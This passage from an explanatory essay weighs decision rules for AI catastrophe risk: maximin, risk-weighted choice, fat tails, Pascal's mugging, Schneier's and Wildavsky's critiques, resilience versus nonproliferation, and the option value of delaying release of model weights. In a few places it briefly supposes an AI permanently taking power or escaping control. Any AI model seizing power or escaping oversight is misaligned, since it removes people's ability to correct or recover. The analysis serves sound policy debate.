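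A range of estimates may be enough to make a decision. Sunstein describes a regulation that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall. A planner can do something similar with the toy table by finding the probabilities at which the best policy changes. If continued progress keeps its 35 percent chance, resilience has a lower expected loss than doing nothing once the chance of very fast progress exceeds about 6 percent. Halting has a lower expected loss than resilience only when that chance exceeds about 49 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent can therefore both support resilience.

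When even a range is unavailable, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and cost $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, the government should ban it, but most governments could easily absorb a $10 million loss. If the worst case were a million deaths and the best case were slightly cheaper advertising, a ban would look much better.

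Following maximin can also exhaust a budget. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with several less severe but still terrible dangers, some of them 90 percent likely. If it spends whatever is necessary to remove the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left to address the dangers that are very likely to occur.

Sunstein draws a possible compromise from experiments on how people would share out goods. Most participants wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A planner could likewise rule out any policy that risks an intolerable loss, then choose the one with the lowest expected loss from the rest. In the toy table, a limit of 80 rules out doing nothing, and the planner chooses resilience. A limit of 60 leaves only halting. The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of α in Hurwicz's rule, but the public could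 more easily debate which losses a country could survive than what α should be.

### Extra weight for bad outcomes

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people may not know the probabilities, so they decide as if the unknown ones were unfavourable. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is for people with this reason. The other is that people may care more about bad outcomes than about good ones even when they know the probabilities, and Buchak has developed a rule for them.

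In Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities and better outcomes less, whereas minimax counts only the worst outcome. One way to set the weights is to square the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. In the toy table, the best result of doing nothing has a probability of 0.60, so its weight is 0.60², or 0.36. The two better results together have a probability of 0.95, and 0.95² is about 0.90. That leaves a weight of about 0.10 for very fast progress, twice its probability. The weighted loss is 26.0 for doing nothing, 20.2 for resilience and 40.5 for halting, so a cautious planner builds resilience.

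Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ over how cautious to be in their own lives, but argues for more caution when they decide for others. If nobody knows how a person feels about risk, the decision-maker should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who discovers broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but can fix the belts first without asking, even if that makes everyone late.

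Giving extra weight to worse outcomes can change which climate policy comes out better for future people. In one of Buchak's examples, unrestricted industry brings a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and a 95 percent chance of a benefit worth 500. Cutting emissions reduces the chance of disaster to 1 percent but also removes the benefit. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected value for future people, at −25 against −100. With a fairly cautious weighting, cutting emissions is much better, at about −248 against −764.

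AI companies also take risks on behalf of people who have not agreed to them, including people not yet born, so the argument seems to apply here too. But Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of a good outcome. Future people would also inherit the benefits of AI, so an overcautious decision could deprive them of a great deal.

### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

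In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed for climate change that very large losses can cause problems even for planners who use expected loss. His argument depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets bigger. The probability falls extremely fast in a distribution with a **thin tail**, such as human height, so nobody needs to plan for a person five metres tall. It falls slowly when the distribution has a **fat tail**, as with the death tolls of wars.

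| Loss | Chance with a fat tail | Added to expected loss | Chance with a thin tail | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10^20 | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10^200 | Almost 0 |

With the thin tail, a planner can stop after the first row. With the fat tail, every row adds as much as the one before, so the total depends on where the planner stops. The total is 3 if the planner stops at 10,000 and 6 if the planner continues to 10 million. Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from climate change has no upper limit and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

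He did not think anyone should pay an infinite amount. A planner can cap the loss, for example at the value of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that the result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how much people would sacrifice to avoid ruin. Even so, an analysis that excludes the most extreme outcomes may miss most of the expected loss.

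Nobody has enough data to say whether AI losses have a fat tail. One reason to suspect they do is that fat tails are common in systems with feedback, and AI that helps build better AI is a feedback loop. Another is that a failure could spread through thousands of firms that rely on the same model.

When the possible loss is vast, even a tiny probability can dominate the calculation. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, 10^16 people will live in that period. A project that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average. By that measure, it is better than a hospital that is certain to save 5,000, though nobody could tell whether the one-in-a-trillion estimate was right or a thousand times too high. Yudkowsky named an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands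 five dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Larger threats may be harder to believe, but the stranger can always raise the number of people faster than the victim's doubts grow.

If planners ignore every probability below some cut-off, the result depends on how they divide up the scenarios. If they split a 1 in 10,000 risk into a thousand more detailed scenarios of 1 in 10 million each, a cut-off of 1 in a million would exclude them all. It is better to group similar scenarios first and then ask for evidence that the group is a realistic possibility. Planners should apply the same standard to catastrophes that a precaution might cause, because there is always some tiny chance of one.

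The main AI scenarios don't depend on tiny probabilities. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave most of the risks they assessed at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Those estimates may be much too high, but even a 1 percent chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, without counting future generations. The Pascal's mugging objection has more force against exotic scenarios, such as an AI that exploits unknown physics.

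### The case against planning for the worst

Bruce Schneier, who popularised the idea of a security mindset, is also a sharp critic of worst-case thinking. He recalls a 2010 conference where a panel of security leaders described their nightmare scenarios, mostly attacks on power grids and financial systems. He later told the audience that his own nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios.

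Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, gives four reasons against basing decisions on the worst case. People who plan this way consider what could go wrong but not what they would lose by preventing it. They expect anyone who wants to act to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. They replace what they know with what they can imagine. And they can defend either side of any question. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse. During the 2010 volcanic ash crisis, planes might have crashed if they flew, but patients might have died waiting for organs if they didn't.

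Each side of a debate about AI can likewise imagine a worst case that supports its view. One side can imagine an AI that kills everyone, and the other can imagine a pandemic that only a more advanced AI could have stopped. Schneier also warns that people who can't wait for proof may act as though an attack were already under way, which can start a conflict that nobody wanted. For example, a government that believed a rival was months from superintelligence might attack its data centres.

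These objections are strong against maximin but much weaker against a rule that weighs worst cases along with everything else. A planner who compares the worst result of acting with the worst result of not acting answers the first and last objections. Schneier wants risk analysis, which requires some estimate of probability. For an unprecedented AI disaster, he too would have to rely partly on imagination.

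In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation (predicting dangers and preventing them) with resilience (coping with dangers after they appear). He argued that people learn to make things safe largely by trial and error, and that regulators prevent this learning if they permit only what has already been proved safe. A society that spends money on dangers that never arrive also has less left for unexpected ones that do. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works well when people can predict a danger accurately, but he thought they can do this less often than they suppose.

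Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have applied similar reasoning to AI. In 2025, AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI will transform society about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because people need time to build products and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool people can control, and recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm for little benefit, just as the halting government loses 40 points under slow progress. A later guide in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter also recommends resilience against more diffuse harms.

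The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) counts an intervention as more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making laws. It argues that such measures aren't always wrong, but that they need a stronger justification.

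Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities out of most people's hands. For nuclear weapons, this has required decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military force. It has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading for good would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. It would then face similar demands with the next powerful technology. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could still defeat the system, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences.

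Past cases also support their view. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared encryption would help criminals. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. Programs have also long been able to find security flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the programs well.

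In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the weaknesses of relying on resilience. For a time, teenagers could bring down leading websites, and earlier government action might have reduced the harm. Schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk from AI-assisted attacks. Restricting access to the best models might help in the short run, and testing them before release could give defenders time. Resilience also requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government has not been good at. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if the government doesn't invest in resilience now, it will have to take more drastic and less effective measures later.

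This is a good case against a permanent ban on capable models, but it allows for more caution than the essay's title suggests. A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. For example, an AI developer can tell software companies about the flaws its model found before releasing the model, which gives them time to fix those flaws. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, as the essay acknowledges, because an attacker can use a new model without first reorganising a company.

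The disagreement is deeper over loss of control. Wildavsky's method of trial and error works only if people survive their errors, and no repair team can help after an AI has permanently taken power. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Mounk reports Narayanan's view that existential threats are a valid worry but that any such effects would take decades. People who accept that forecast have little reason to halt AI now, while those who doubt it need protection that works before the disaster.

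### What people cannot undo

A loss that people can never recover from deserves extra weight because it also takes away later choices. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 90 percent chance that they are harmless and would bring benefits of 100, and a 10 percent chance that they are dangerous and would cause losses of 500. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40, so it looks worthwhile.

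Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the weights are dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits of publishing by 10. The company would then publish only if the weights were harmless, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 90, or 81. That is about twice the value of publishing now, because nobody can recall published weights. If the company could withdraw them as soon as a problem appeared, it would have much less reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open **option value**.

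Option value doesn't justify every delay. If the company spent the year without learning anything and then published anyway, the result would be worth only 31. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient who dies during the year can't benefit from a safer release. So a proposal for a pause should explain what people will find out or build during it.

Acting late can also lead to losses, because protection takes time to build. Suppose the government in the toy table considers a fourth policy of building resilience only when a signpost appears. It loses nothing if progress is slow. If progress continues, the backups arrive slightly late and the loss is 20. If progress is very fast, they arrive too late and the loss is 100. With the original probabilities, the expected loss is 12, lower than for any other policy. This is a serious argument for waiting, and a reason to agree on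 signposts. But once the chance of very fast progress exceeds 14.5 percent, the government does better to start building at once. Several of the forecasters who changed their minds in November 2026 would probably put the chance higher than that.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* considers whether this difference in consequences should lead governments to plan for the shortest timelines. If they prepare in the 2020s and transformative AI arrives only in 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff that are useful anyway. If it arrives in the early 2030s and they have not prepared, the harm could be severe. But badly designed rules can protect large companies from small competitors and slow defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument that preparing too late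 is worse than preparing too early would justify almost any spending on safety.

RAND argues for basing security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous AI capability would do far more harm than building a testing facility too early. Retraining programmes can start later, but governments need to set them up in advance, because passing the laws and training the staff take years.

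Other proposals from 2026 follow a similar logic. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 "low-regret" ideas from the think tank IFP for dealing with AI that automates AI research. "Low-regret" usually means that a policy would cost little if the danger never arrived, as resilience costs only 10 under slow progress, whereas Savage's rule also counts the regret of having done too little. Clark's *Import AI 473* describes a RAND paper on superintelligence that recommends spending money now to keep the United States' options open, because nobody knows which strategy is best.

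The AI Futures Project would go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, so that the world has time to prepare. The best argument for the plan is that people could still build superintelligence later, whereas a disastrous one might leave them no further choices. But the delay would need governments to watch and restrain AI developers for more than a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning applies here, because a government's emergency powers can be hard to take back.
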